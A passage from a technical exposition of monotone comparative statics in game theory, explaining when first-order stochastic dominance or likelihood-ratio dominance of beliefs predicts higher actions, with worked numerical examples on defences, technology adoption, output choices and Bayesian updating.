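With more than two actions, the same argument applies to each pair. If an action is best under f, its expected gain over any lower action is at least zero under f, and therefore also under a dominating belief g. No lower action can do better than it under g, though a higher one may. When several actions tie for best, the highest of them is at least as high under g as under f, and so is the lowest. Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, proves a general version known as Topkis's monotonicity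 theorem. The theorem does not require payoffs to be continuous or concave, so it applies to a firm that can only build whole factories.

### Why FOSD is also necessary

Suppose g does not dominate f in FOSD. Then for some threshold, the probability q of a type above it under g is lower than the probability p under f. Let c lie strictly between q and p, and suppose the player can take an action that, relative to not taking it, gains 1 − c if the opponent's type is above the threshold and loses c otherwise. The gain is larger above the threshold, so the payoffs have increasing differences. The expected gain is p − c > 0 under f and q − c < 0 under g, so the player takes the action under f but not under g.

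The defence from the opening example has this form. It cost 2 and saved 7 against a strong opponent, so it was worth buying only if the probability of a strong opponent was above 2/7, or about 0.286. Belief A puts that probability at 0.3, so the defence was worth buying under A, but not under (0.1, 0.65, 0.25), which puts it at 0.25.

A single decision can also test every threshold at once. *Order on Types based on Monotone Comparative Statics* (Kunimoto and Yamashita, 2018) constructs one in which the player names a number β for each threshold. The player receives β if the opponent's type is above the threshold and pays β²/2 either way, so the best β is the probability that the type is above the threshold. Someone with belief A names 0.7 for "at least middling" and 0.3 for "strong". The belief rises in FOSD exactly when every number rises or stays the same.

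The necessity result concerns predictions that must hold for all payoffs with increasing differences. For one known payoff function, a weaker condition than FOSD may be enough. For example, with gains of −3, 1 and 2, moving from belief A to (0.1, 0.65, 0.25) raises the expected gain from 0.1 to 0.85, although FOSD does not rank the two beliefs.

Likelihood-ratio dominance is an unnecessary assumption here. The conclusion already holds for every pair that FOSD ranks, and the extra assumption would exclude the move from A to B. It also does not guarantee a larger response, since the expected gain is higher under B than under C. *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (1998) describes a trade-off between assumptions about payoffs and assumptions about distributions. A stricter ordering is useful when the payoff assumption is weaker, for instance when the gain has single crossing but does not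 rise throughout.

### When the opponent responds too

So far the opponent's behaviour has been fixed. In equilibrium, opponents also adjust, and their adjustment could undo the player's. This does not happen when actions are strategic complements, meaning that the gain from a higher action rises with the actions of others. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (1990) lists arms races, bank runs and technology adoption among its examples.

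Van Zandt and Vives (2007), in *Monotone equilibria in Bayesian games of strategic complementarities*, prove the main result for such games with private information. Besides strategic complements, they make two assumptions:

- The gain from a higher action never falls as any player's type rises, including the player's own.
- A player with a higher type holds an FOSD-higher belief about the others' types.

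Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, notes that affiliation among the types is sufficient for the belief assumption but not necessary. Independent types also satisfy it, because a player's beliefs then do not vary with their own type.

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player chooses a best response, given its belief and the other players' strategies. Under these assumptions, and some technical conditions, there is a greatest equilibrium and a least one. To find the greatest, we start with every type taking the highest possible action, and in each round we replace every type's action with its highest best response. The first round can only lower actions. Lower actions by others reduce the gain from a high action, so each later round can also only lower them. The actions converge to the greatest equilibrium. Starting from the lowest actions and taking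 lowest best responses gives the least equilibrium.

In every round, higher types take higher actions. A higher type gains more from a high action directly. It also expects its opponents to have higher types and therefore to take higher actions, because their strategies in the previous round were increasing in type.

Now suppose the players' beliefs rise in FOSD. By the single-player argument, each round of either process gives actions at least as high as the same round did under the old beliefs. The greatest and least equilibria therefore rise or stay the same, so FOSD is enough for the equilibrium result too.

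Two firms each choose whether to adopt a new technology. Adopting alone is worth −3 to a weak firm, −2 to a middling one and 1 to a strong one. Adopting is worth 4 more if the other firm also adopts, and not adopting is worth 0. Each firm has the same belief about the other's type.

| Belief | Adopters in the least equilibrium | Adopters in the greatest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong only | All types |
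| C | Strong only | All types |
| B | All types | All types |

We find the least equilibrium by starting with nobody adopting. A strong firm adopts even then. Under A, a middling firm then expects a bonus of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which does not cover its loss of 2, so only strong firms adopt. The same happens under C, where the expected bonus is 1.8. Under B it is 2.4, so middling firms adopt as well. That raises the probability of adoption to 0.8 and the expected bonus to 3.2, which is enough for weak firms to adopt too. B therefore leads more types of firm to adopt than A does, even though B does not likelihood-ratio dominate A.

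A change in one firm's belief can be enough. Suppose firm 1 moves to B while firm 2 keeps belief A, and both know this. Firm 1 now adopts when middling. Firm 2 therefore expects firm 1 to adopt with probability 0.7, so it also adopts when middling. Firm 1 then adopts when weak too, and firm 2 follows.

If firm 2 does not learn of the change, and firm 1 knows that, the process stops after firm 1's middling type, so what firms believe about each other's beliefs also matters. Kunimoto and Yamashita compare whole hierarchies of beliefs, which start with a player's belief about the state that affects payoffs, then its joint belief about that state and the others' beliefs, and so on. They show that a type takes a higher action in the least and greatest equilibria of every game in their class exactly when its beliefs are FOSD-higher at every level. In a game that a few rounds of reasoning can solve,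 only the first few levels matter.

Van Zandt and Vives do not require a common prior, a single distribution from which all players derive their beliefs by conditioning on their own types. So if there were a third firm, one of its rivals could hold belief A about it and the other belief B, with no private information to explain the difference. This is useful in models of speculation. In an example from Kunimoto and Yamashita, two traders pay a small fee to enter a market for an asset worth the same to both, and trade is possible only if their priors differ.

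### Which equilibrium, and how far it moves

The theorem ranks the two extreme equilibria, but equilibria between them need not follow the same pattern. Under A, the two-firm game has a third equilibrium, in which middling and strong firms adopt. This equilibrium disappears under C because the probability that the other firm is at least middling rises from 0.7 to 0.8, which makes weak firms want to adopt too.

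An intermediate equilibrium can even move down. Vives analyses adoption by a very large number of firms whose costs are normally distributed. A firm adopts if its cost is below a cut-off, and in the simplest version its benefit equals the share of firms that adopt. If costs are independent with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, there are three equilibrium cut-offs. All three change if the mean falls to 0.45, which is an upward FOSD shift when lower costs count as higher types.

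| Mean cost | Least cut-off | Middle cut-off | Greatest cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.993 |
| 0.45 | 0.015 | 0.40 | 0.997 |

The fall in the middle cut-off is a poor prediction of what firms would do. If they start at 0.5 and learn that others' costs have fallen, their best response is a cut-off of about 0.6, and further best responses raise it to 0.997. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, state the general result that after a change in payoffs that favours higher actions, repeated best responses lead from any old equilibrium to a new one at least as high. But the theorem does not rule out a sudden loss of confidence in which firms jump from the greatest equilibrium to the least just as their beliefs improve.

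This problem disappears when there is only one equilibrium. In Vives's game, this is guaranteed if costs are spread widely enough, or if their correlation is high enough but not perfect. When the standard deviation of costs is 0.2, the correlation must be above about 0.6.

If costs are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the equilibrium is also unique. Lowering the mean from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.54 if firms expected others to keep their old cut-off. Once firms also respond to each other's higher cut-offs, it reaches 0.566.

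### Strategic substitutes

Actions are strategic substitutes when the gain from a higher action falls as others' actions rise. The standard example is firms choosing how much to produce, because a rival's output lowers the price. For one player with a fixed view of what each type does, the same argument holds with the direction reversed. The incremental gain is now nonincreasing in the rival's output, so an FOSD-higher belief about that output lowers the best response.

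With two players, reversing the order of one player's actions, so that "higher" means producing less, turns the game into one of strategic complements. The order of that player's types must be reversed too. If firm 1 comes to think firm 2 is stronger, the extreme equilibria move towards less output by firm 1 and more by firm 2.

If both firms revise their beliefs upward, each expecting a stronger rival, the two changes push each firm's output in opposite directions. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and each firm has a unit cost of 3 and expects the other's cost to be 3. Each produces 3 units. If firm 1 lowers its estimate of firm 2's cost to 1.5, and firm 2 knows this, firm 1 cuts output to 2.5 and firm 2 raises it to 3.25. If instead firm 1 lowers its estimate to 2.5 while firm 2 lowers its estimate of firm 1's cost to 1, and each knows the other's estimate, firm 1 raises output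 to 3.17. It produces more despite thinking its rival is stronger, because it expects the rival to produce less.

With three firms, reversing the order of one firm's actions no longer works, as Yildiz points out, because the other two are still substitutes for each other. If two firms' orders are reversed, those two are still substitutes. If firm 1 cuts output and firm 2 expands, firm 3 may cut or expand, depending on which of them is its closer competitor. Vives and Vravosinos describe conditions under which an equilibrium still exists and is unique, for example when each firm cares only about total output and responds less than one for one to the output of others. These conditions do not by themselves determine which way each firm moves when beliefs change.

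### Players with more than one belief

The argument so far assumes that a player holds a single probability distribution. Someone who has little evidence about an opponent may instead consider several distributions possible and judge each action by its lowest expected payoff across them. Economists call this maxmin expected utility. It complicates the argument because the worst distribution for one action need not be the worst for another.

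For example, an investor considers two beliefs about a partner's type, A and (0.1, 0.65, 0.25). A small investment pays 0, 20 or 20 with a weak, middling or strong partner, and a large one pays −53, −33 or 167. Switching from the small investment to the large one changes the payoff by −53, −53 or 147, so payoffs have increasing differences.

| Belief | Small investment | Large investment |
|---|---|---|
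| A | 14 | 21 |
| (0.1, 0.65, 0.25) | 18 | 15 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 16 | 23 |

At first the worst cases are 14 for the small investment and 15 for the large one, so the investor chooses the large one. Good news then replaces A with (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which first-order dominates A, and leaves the other belief unchanged. The worst cases become 16 and 15, and the investor switches to the small investment. Raising one belief in the set without lowering any other can therefore lower the investor's choice.

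Dziewulski and Quah, in *Comparative Statics With Linear Objectives* (2024), extend FOSD to sets of beliefs using the parallelogram order. This order requires that, for any belief f in the old set and any belief g in the new set, there be a belief f\* in the old set and a belief g\* in the new set such that f + g = f\* + g\* for every type, and g dominates f\* in FOSD. The four beliefs are then the corners of a parallelogram.

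Let g be the new belief that is worst for the higher action, and f the old belief that was worst for the lower action. The higher action's old worst-case payoff was at most its payoff under the old belief f\*, and the lower action's new worst-case payoff is at most its payoff under the new belief g\*. Since g\* − f equals g − f\*, the difference between the higher and lower actions' worst-case payoffs changes by at least the sum over types of [g(t) − f\*(t)] × (incremental gain at t). This sum is nonnegative because g dominates f\* and the gain is nondecreasing.

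The condition holds if every belief in the set shifts by the same amounts. If the good news also moves a probability of 0.1 from weak to middling in the investor's other belief, the worst cases become 16 and 17, and the investor keeps the large investment. In the supplement to their article, Dziewulski and Quah apply the set version of FOSD to decisions that unfold over time.

A weaker condition is enough when one action is safe, meaning its payoff does not depend on the opponent, because only the worst belief for the other action matters. If the lower action is safe, it is enough that every new belief dominates some old one. If the higher action is safe, it is enough that for every old belief there is a new one that dominates it.

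Sets of beliefs also arise in global games, where each player sees a noisy signal of a common state. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) shows that global games remain games of strategic complements when players judge each action by its worst case. In the paper's introductory example, many players decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails. The project succeeds only if the state is good, which has probability one half, and more than two thirds of the players invest. If signals carry no information and everyone knows it, either everyone invests or nobody does.

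Now suppose signals are correct with some unknown probability between 1/2 and 1. A player with a bad signal fears that it is accurate and stays out. A player with a good signal fears that it is worthless. In that case half of the others have bad signals and will stay out, so the project will fail. In the only equilibrium, therefore, nobody invests.

Alternatively, each player may hold one belief, while the others know only that it belongs to some set. *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information* considers sets with a highest and a lowest belief in the FOSD order. Under its assumptions, which include a unique best response to each belief, these two beliefs determine the range of actions that players can justify by reasoning about one another's rationality. If the set consists of A, C and B, removing C does not change that range.

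## When a higher action pays only against high enough opponents: the likelihood ratio is needed

Some defences are wasted on weak opponents, valuable against middling ones and nearly useless against strong ones, who break through anyway. Suppose buying such a defence changes the player's payoff by −24, 20 and 1 against the three types, from weakest to strongest. The expected gain is 1.1 under A, 2.65 under C and −0.2 under B. A player who buys the defence under A would therefore also buy it under C but not under B, even though B dominates both A and C in FOSD.

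Moving from A to B lowers the expected gain by 1.3. The lower probability of a weak opponent adds 2.4, but the lower probability of a middling opponent subtracts 4, and the higher probability of a strong one adds only 0.3. With increasing differences the expected gain could not fall, because the probability taken from the middling type would go to a type against which the defence was worth at least as much.

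The gain from the higher action has single crossing, meaning its sign changes at most once, from negative to positive, as the opponent's type rises. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, describes single crossing as an ordinal generalisation of increasing differences. It depends only on which action is better against each type, not by how much.

Risk aversion often produces single crossing without increasing differences. An increasing utility function preserves the sign of any difference in money but not its size. So, as Quah and Strulovici (2012) note in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, if money payoffs have increasing differences, the utility of those payoffs has single crossing but usually not increasing differences. For example, an investor may face these payoffs with three types of partner:

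| | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small investment | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Large investment | 11 | 32 | 1,020 |
| Gain in money | −9 | 12 | 20 |
| Gain in log utility | −0.598 | 0.470 | 0.020 |

Moving from A to B raises the expected gain in money from 8.1 to 12.6, so a risk-neutral investor has more reason to choose the large investment. An investor with logarithmic utility has an expected utility gain of 0.015 under A, 0.054 under C and −0.014 under B, and so chooses the large investment under A and C but the small one under B. FOSD is enough to predict the risk-neutral investor's response, but not that of the investor with logarithmic utility.

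### Why a rising ratio is enough

If the incremental gain from a higher action has single crossing and belief g likelihood-ratio dominates belief f, then the higher action is worth choosing under g whenever it is worth choosing under f. The argument goes back to Karlin and Rubin. Athey (2002) states it as a lemma in *Monotone Comparative Statics under Uncertainty*.

To prove it, suppose both beliefs give every type positive probability. Let φ(t) be the incremental gain, let r(t) = g(t)/f(t), and let t\* be the lowest type against which the gain is positive. (If there is no such type, the higher action is never strictly better and the result is trivial.) Then for every type t,

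φ(t)[r(t) − r(t\*)] ≥ 0.

Below t\*, neither factor is positive, and from t\* upwards, neither is negative. Multiplying by f(t) and adding up over all types gives

expected gain under g ≥ r(t\*) × expected gain under f.

Since r(t\*) is positive, the expected gain under g is nonnegative whenever the expected gain under f is. For the defence, t\* is the middling type, where the ratio of C to A is 0.875. The expected gain under A is 1.1, so the expected gain under C must be at least 0.875 × 1.1 = 0.96. It is 2.65.

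With more than two actions, the result applies to each pair if payoffs have single-crossing differences, meaning that the gain from the higher action of every pair has single crossing. The highest and lowest best responses then never fall when the belief rises in the likelihood-ratio order, by the same reasoning as for increasing differences.

We can also see why the ratio matters by multiplying each type's probability by the size of the player's gain or loss from buying the defence against that type. The player should buy the defence when more than half of the total comes from types against which the player gains from it.

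| Belief | Weak × 24 | Middling × 20 | Strong × 1 | Share on types where the defence pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 | 8 | 0.3 | 54% |
| C | 4.8 | 7 | 0.45 | 61% |
| B | 4.8 | 4 | 0.6 | 49% |

Weighting by the stakes multiplies both beliefs by the same number at each type, so the ratio of one belief to the other doesn't change. The weighting therefore always preserves likelihood-ratio dominance, but it may not preserve first-order stochastic dominance. Here, the strong type is the only one that B makes more likely than A does, and the low stakes against strong opponents give that increase almost no weight.

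### Athey's pair of conditions

Athey's Theorem 2 concerns a player whose belief p(t|θ) depends on a parameter θ, such as a signal. It combines an assumption about payoffs with an assumption about beliefs:

- The payoffs have single-crossing differences in the action and the type.
- The density p(t|θ) is log-supermodular, which for a family of beliefs is another name for the MLRP.

Together, the two assumptions imply that the best action never falls as θ rises. Neither can be weakened if the analyst knows only that the other holds. If the density is not log-supermodular, there are payoffs with single-crossing differences for which the best action falls. If the payoffs lack single-crossing differences, there is a log-supermodular density for which the best action falls.

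Suppose a higher action is better than a lower one against some type but worse against a higher type. A player who is certain of the lower type takes the higher action, and a player who is certain of the higher type does not, even though the second player's belief likelihood-ratio dominates the first's.

For the part about beliefs, suppose that g/f falls between two neighbouring types, t and the next one up, t′. Let the higher action lose f(t′) against t and gain f(t) against t′. Under f, the loss and the gain have the same expected size and cancel. Under g, the expected gain is

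g(t′)f(t) − g(t)f(t′),

which is negative because the ratio falls. A tiny loss against every type below t and a tiny gain against every type above t′ make the sign change exactly once. A small bonus at t′ then makes the player strictly prefer the higher action under f, and if the bonus is small enough, the player still rejects it under g.

The opening example comes from this recipe. The ratio of B's probability to A's falls from weak to middling opponents, to which A assigns probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. The recipe gives a loss of 0.4 against weak opponents and a gain of 0.3 against middling ones, or −24 and 18 after multiplying by 60. Raising 18 to 20 and adding a gain of 1 against strong opponents gives the defence's gains and losses in the example.

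*Strictly Speaking* (Orrillo, 2026) uses a similar construction for continuous types. Where the ratio fails to rise, Orrillo picks two short intervals of types. The action loses 1 on the lower interval and gains a constant on the upper one, with the constant set so that the expected gain under the lower belief is zero. The expected gain under the higher belief is then zero or negative.

This construction is part of a proof about strict preferences. Suppose a player is indifferent between two actions at one value of θ. Orrillo shows that the player strictly prefers the higher action at every higher value of θ, for every single-crossing gain that is not zero almost everywhere, if and only if the likelihood ratio strictly increases with the type.

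Even a strictly increasing likelihood ratio does not guarantee that the expected gain has a positive slope where it crosses zero. In Orrillo's example, types lie between 0 and 2, the action loses 1 against types up to 1 and gains 1 against higher ones, and the density is proportional to exp(tθ³). The expected gain is tanh(θ³/2), which changes from negative to positive at θ = 0 but has zero slope there. If the action's payoff falls by 0.001 against every type, the player's switching point rises from 0 to about 0.126. The slope can't be used to estimate this change, because that would require dividing by zero.

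A positive slope requires the derivative of log p(t|θ) with respect to θ to increase strictly with the type. *Bidding with Securities* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2005), which studies auctions where bidders offer securities instead of cash, contains a lemma that derives a positive slope from the likelihood-ratio property alone. Orrillo gives a counterexample that meets the paper's assumptions. The paper's ranking of the seller's revenues still holds, though Orrillo's proof for first-price auctions adds a regularity condition on the securities.

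### When a weaker ordering is enough

Athey shows that likelihood-ratio dominance is necessary for predictions that must hold for every single-crossing payoff. If the analyst knows more about the payoff than that it is single-crossing, a weaker condition is often enough.

If the analyst knows that the action loses against all types below a particular type and gains against that type and all higher ones, the prediction requires only that no ratio g(t)/f(t) below that type exceed any ratio at or above it. The proof is the same as before, with r(t\*) replaced by any number between the two groups of ratios. If the condition fails, some type in the lower group has a higher ratio than some type in the upper group, and the construction with one loss and one gain produces a reversal.

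The ratios of B to A are 0.67 for weak opponents, 0.5 for middling ones and 2 for strong ones. If a defence is worthwhile only against strong opponents, the condition holds, because 0.67 and 0.5 are both below 2. A player who chooses such a defence under A will also choose it under B, whatever the sizes of the losses and the gain. If a defence is also worthwhile against middling opponents, the condition fails, because 0.67 is above 0.5. Requiring the condition at every possible crossing point is the same as requiring likelihood-ratio dominance.

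When the crossing point is known, even FOSD may be unnecessary. The belief (0.33, 0.27, 0.4) gives both weak and strong opponents more probability than A does, so it does not dominate A in FOSD. Its ratios to A are 1.1, 0.675 and 1.33. The ratio is highest for strong opponents, so if a defence is worth buying only against them, anyone who buys it under A also buys it under this belief.

If the gain never falls as the type rises once it is positive, hazard-rate dominance is enough, even when the analyst does not know where the sign changes. Let k be the probability under g of a type at or above the crossing point, divided by the same probability under f. Under hazard-rate dominance, g/f is at most k at every type below the crossing point. For any threshold at or above that point, the probability of a type above the threshold is at least k times as high under g as under f. A nondecreasing positive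 gain is a sum of positive steps that start at such thresholds. Moving from f to g therefore multiplies the expected losses by at most k and the expected gains by at least k, so if the gains at least offset the losses under f, they also do under g.

B hazard-rate dominates A, so the defence fails under B only because its value drops against strong opponents. If the gain against them were 20 instead of 1, the expected gain would rise from 6.8 under A to 11.2 under B. (For this particular payoff, any gain above 4/3 against strong opponents would be enough to keep the player buying under B.)

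By the mirror-image argument, reverse-hazard-rate dominance is enough when the gain never falls while it is negative and then stays positive, even if it rises and falls there. Each ordering in this table is also necessary if the prediction must hold for every gain of the kind described.

| What the analyst knows about the incremental gain | Condition on the beliefs |
|---|---|
| It never falls as the type rises | FOSD |
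| It has single crossing and never falls once positive | Hazard-rate dominance |
| It has single crossing and never falls while negative | Reverse-hazard-rate dominance |
| It has single crossing | Likelihood-ratio dominance |
| It changes sign at a known type | Every ratio below that type is at most every ratio from it upwards |

### Adding gains together

The sum of two single-crossing functions may not be single-crossing. Suppose the opening defence also has a running cost of 2. A constant cost has single crossing because its sign never changes. With this cost included, the defence changes the player's payoff by −26, 18 and −1, which crosses zero twice. The expected gain is 0.65 under C but −1 for a player certain of a strong opponent, so that player gives up the defence even though certainty of a strong opponent likelihood-ratio dominates C. Increasing differences do not have this problem,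 since subtracting a constant from a nondecreasing function leaves it nondecreasing.

Sums also arise when the gain depends on something besides the opponent's type, such as the weather, and the player has to average over it. Even if the gain has single crossing in every kind of weather, the average may not. Quah and Strulovici showed that every sum of two single-crossing functions φ and ψ with nonnegative weights has single crossing exactly when φ and ψ satisfy a condition they call signed-ratio monotonicity. It requires that wherever φ is negative and ψ is positive, the ratio −φ/ψ is not higher at any higher type, and that the same holds with φ and ψ exchanged.

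The running cost fails this test because its ratio to the defence's gain rises from 2/20 = 0.1 at the middling type to 2/1 = 2 at the strong type. With a weight of 0.1 on the defence's gain, the weighted gain minus the cost is 0 at middling and −1.9 at strong. Any slightly larger weight makes this difference positive at middling and negative at strong, which violates single crossing.

For more than two functions, checking every pair is enough. This can be laborious, because passing the test is not transitive. In one of Quah and Strulovici's examples, s² + 1 passes with both s³ and e^(−s), but s³ and e^(−s) do not pass with each other.

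The likelihood-ratio theorem is a case of this condition, as a footnote in Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019), *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, suggests. For each opponent type t, φ(t)p(t|θ) is a function of θ whose sign never changes, so it has single crossing. The sum of these functions over types is the expected gain. Signed-ratio monotonicity restricts only pairs of types whose gains have opposite signs. For such a pair, it requires that the odds of the positive-gain type against the negative-gain type never fall as θ rises. This gives the weaker condition on ratios in the last row of the table above if the crossing point is known, and the MLRP if the crossing point could be anywhere.

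Quah and Strulovici apply their condition to a monopolist that faces uncertain demand and learns that its marginal cost has fallen. A risk-neutral firm would produce more, but a firm that maximises expected utility might not, because the utility gain from extra output may lose the single-crossing property when averaged over states of demand. Their condition holds if risk aversion decreases with wealth and if, in states with higher demand, the price is higher and proportionally less sensitive to output. *Contesting fake news* (2025) shows that a player's marginal payoff has the single-crossing property by splitting it into four terms and checking them in pairs.

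A family of gains passes the test exactly when there is a single positive function of the type such that dividing every gain by it makes them all rise with the type. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (2022) proves this for a strict, differentiable version of the condition, and *Persuasion and Matching* (2023) gives a related result. The analyst can then multiply the beliefs by this function and treat the rescaled gains as having increasing differences. FOSD between the rescaled beliefs is enough for the prediction, and likelihood-ratio dominance between the original beliefs guarantees that FOSD holds.

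Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, connect the condition to risk aversion. Suppose a player compares one action with a gamble over several others. The gain from choosing the action is a weighted sum of its gains over each action in the gamble. This gain has single crossing in the opponent's type if a player who prefers the action to the gamble against one type also prefers it against every higher type. Curello and colleagues show that this holds for every action and every gamble exactly when the player's payoffs become more risk-averse as the opponent's type rises. They also correct the general theorem of Quah and Strulovici, whose printed statement omits the requirement that each function have single crossing by itself.

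### Comparing only the actions that matter

Single-crossing differences require the sign of the payoff difference to change at most once for every pair of actions, including pairs that no sensible player would choose between. Quah and Strulovici, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, drop some of these comparisons. Their condition applies to a pair of actions only when, against the lower type, the higher action is at least as good as every action between the two and the lower action itself. The higher action must then be at least as good as the lower action against every higher type, and strictly better if it was strictly better against the lower type.

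In their main example, a firm chooses its capacity before it knows demand. Suppose the price is 1, each unit of capacity costs 0.1, and demand is either 2 or 3. Producing a unit costs 0.1 when demand is 2 and 0.88 when demand is 3.

| Capacity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if demand is 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Profit if demand is 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

A capacity of 4 beats a capacity of 1 when demand is 2 but loses to it when demand is 3, so single crossing fails. This doesn't matter here, because 4 is never the best choice. The best capacity rises from 2 to 3 as demand rises, and the weaker condition holds. The same structure arises when a player must choose the size of a garrison before knowing the size of the attack.

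Quah and Strulovici prove that the conclusion of Athey's theorem still holds under this condition. If the belief about demand rises in the likelihood-ratio order, the best capacity does not fall. An earlier result by Ormiston and Schlee (1993) assumed that the expected payoff has a single peak, but it may not have one even when the payoff in every state does.

Under the weaker condition, the prediction holds only when the player can choose any action within some range. If the firm could build only capacities of 1 or 4, it would choose 4 for a demand of 2 but 1 for a demand of 3. With two actions, the weaker condition reduces to ordinary single crossing, so the opening defence still shows that FOSD is not enough.

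### Choices with no natural order

A plan that does well against weak and strong opponents but badly against middling ones is neither higher nor lower than a plan with the opposite strengths. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, study such choices without assuming any order on the options. They require only that the preference between any two options switch at most once, in either direction, as a parameter θ rises. Except in some cases of indifference, this is equivalent to each option being chosen over an interval of θ values, whatever else is available.

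A likelihood-ratio dominant belief does not always lead to a higher action. Suppose plan X has payoffs of 1, 0 and 6 against weak, middling and strong opponents, while plan Y has payoffs of 0, 5 and 0. Each type is δ times as likely as the one below it, so a belief with a higher δ likelihood-ratio dominates one with a lower δ. The player prefers Y when δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, and X when δ is lower or higher. Whichever plan is ranked higher, the choice does not rise steadily with δ. Kartik and colleagues use the same numbers for consumption over three periods, where δ measures patience.

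Their main theorem covers settings where, for any two options, a third gives every θ a weighted average of the two payoffs. When θ has a lowest and a highest value, the preference between any two options switches at most once as θ rises if and only if preferences can be represented as a weighted average of the preferences at those two values, with the weight on the highest never falling as θ rises.

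If a player can choose any plan of payoffs across opponent types, all the beliefs must be mixtures of two fixed beliefs to guarantee that the player never switches plans and then switches back. The expected gain from choosing one plan over another is then linear in the weight on either fixed belief, so it can cross zero only once. If three beliefs do not lie on a line, the player will switch between some pair of plans and then switch back.

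Mixtures of A and B satisfy the condition, although B does not likelihood-ratio dominate A. As the weight on B rises from 0 to 1, the expected gain from the opening defence falls steadily from 1.1 to −0.2, so the player switches only once, away from the defence. The theorem limits the number of switches but not their direction. *A Constructive Characterization of Optimal Bundling* (2025) takes the same approach to a monopolist choosing which bundles of goods to sell, where any ordering of the bundles would be arbitrary.

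Kartik and colleagues also apply the theorem to a sender who knows something relevant and sends a message to a receiver whose preferences the sender does not know. The message has no direct effect on payoffs. Each message gives the sender a lottery over the receiver's decisions. If the sender's preference between any two lotteries switches at most once as the sender's type rises, then in equilibrium an interval of sender types uses each message, provided that no two messages in use are equivalent for every sender type. This requirement is demanding. Suppose the sender's loss is the distance between the decision and the sender's ideal, raised to some positive power. With at least three sender types, the requirement holds only when the power is 2.

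A weaker condition is enough for the interval result if the only uncertainty is how far the receiver's preferred decision lies above or below the sender's type. A message that makes the receiver expect a higher type then moves the whole lottery over decisions upward, so FOSD ranks any two of the lotteries. The sender's payoff then needs only strictly increasing differences in the decision and the sender's type.

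## Revising beliefs after seeing what an opponent does

In many contests, a player sees the opponent move before having to choose again, and that move is evidence about the opponent's type. Suppose two observers watch the same opponent, and one expects it to be stronger than the other does. If likelihood-ratio dominance ranks their beliefs, the beliefs keep the same order after any move both observers see. If only first-order stochastic dominance ranks them, some moves leave the beliefs unranked and others reverse their order.

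### Two observers and one piece of evidence

Let p(x|t) be the probability that an opponent of type t makes move x. Seen as a function of t, these probabilities are the likelihoods of the move. An observer who starts with belief f (the prior) and sees x applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each f(t) by p(x|t) and divides by the total, P_f(x), so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The result is the posterior, f(t|x). If a second observer has prior g and uses the same likelihoods, then

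g(t|x)/f(t|x) = [g(t)/f(t)] × [P_f(x)/P_g(x)].

The likelihoods cancel, and the last factor is the same for every type. The ratio of the posteriors therefore rises and falls across types exactly where the ratio of the priors does, apart from any types that the move rules out. If the ratio of the priors never falls as the type increases, neither does the ratio of the posteriors, however many moves the observers see.

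Unlike likelihood-ratio dominance, FOSD between two beliefs can fail once both are updated on the same observation. Suppose the opponent has not attacked. In the first row of this table, a strong opponent would certainly have attacked by now, and the other two types are equally likely to have held back. In the second row, a strong opponent is a tenth as likely to have held back as either of the other types.

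| Evidence | A becomes | B becomes | C becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out the strong type | (3/7, 4/7, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (4/11, 7/11, 0) |
| Makes it ten times less likely | (0.41, 0.55, 0.04) | (0.43, 0.43, 0.13) | (0.34, 0.59, 0.08) |

B dominated A before the evidence, but A dominates B in the first row. In the second row, neither dominates the other, because B gives more probability than A to both weak and strong opponents. C still dominates A in both rows. Weaker evidence can also undo the ranking of A and B, which fails whenever strong opponents are less than one-sixth as likely as the others to hold back. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) gives another three-state example in which Bayes' rule reverses an FOSD ranking.

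Updating is guaranteed to preserve the likelihood-ratio ranking of two beliefs if both observers use the same likelihoods, but it can reverse the ranking if they don't. Suppose the opponent mobilises its troops. An observer with belief A thinks the three types do this with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and moves to (0.12, 0.40, 0.48). An observer with belief C thinks mobilisation is usually a bluff, with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and moves to (0.38, 0.41, 0.21). The second observer expected a stronger opponent than the first did, and now expects a weaker one. When likelihoods differ, the ratio of C's posterior to A's is proportional to the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods, so the ranking is preserved only if this product never falls as the type gets stronger. In a game the likelihoods come from the opponent's strategy, so observers who disagree about the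 strategy may draw opposite conclusions from the same move.

### When one move is better news than another

A single observer can also compare two moves that the opponent might make. Milgrom calls signal x more favourable than signal y if, from every prior that leaves some doubt about the type, the posterior after x strictly dominates the posterior after y in FOSD. The signal can be anything with a known probability under each type, such as a satellite photograph or a financial report. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* states the definition in a weak form that allows ties, and in that form the theorem is as follows. The posterior after x dominates the posterior after y in FOSD from every prior if and only if

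p(x|t′)p(y|t) ≥ p(x|t)p(y|t′) whenever t′ is above t.

If all the likelihoods are positive, this means that p(x|t)/p(y|t) never falls as the type rises.

The condition is sufficient because, for any prior, dividing the posterior after x by the posterior after y cancels the prior and leaves p(x|t)/p(y|t) times a constant. Under the condition, this ratio never falls as t increases, so the posterior after x likelihood-ratio dominates the posterior after y and therefore also first-order stochastically dominates it.

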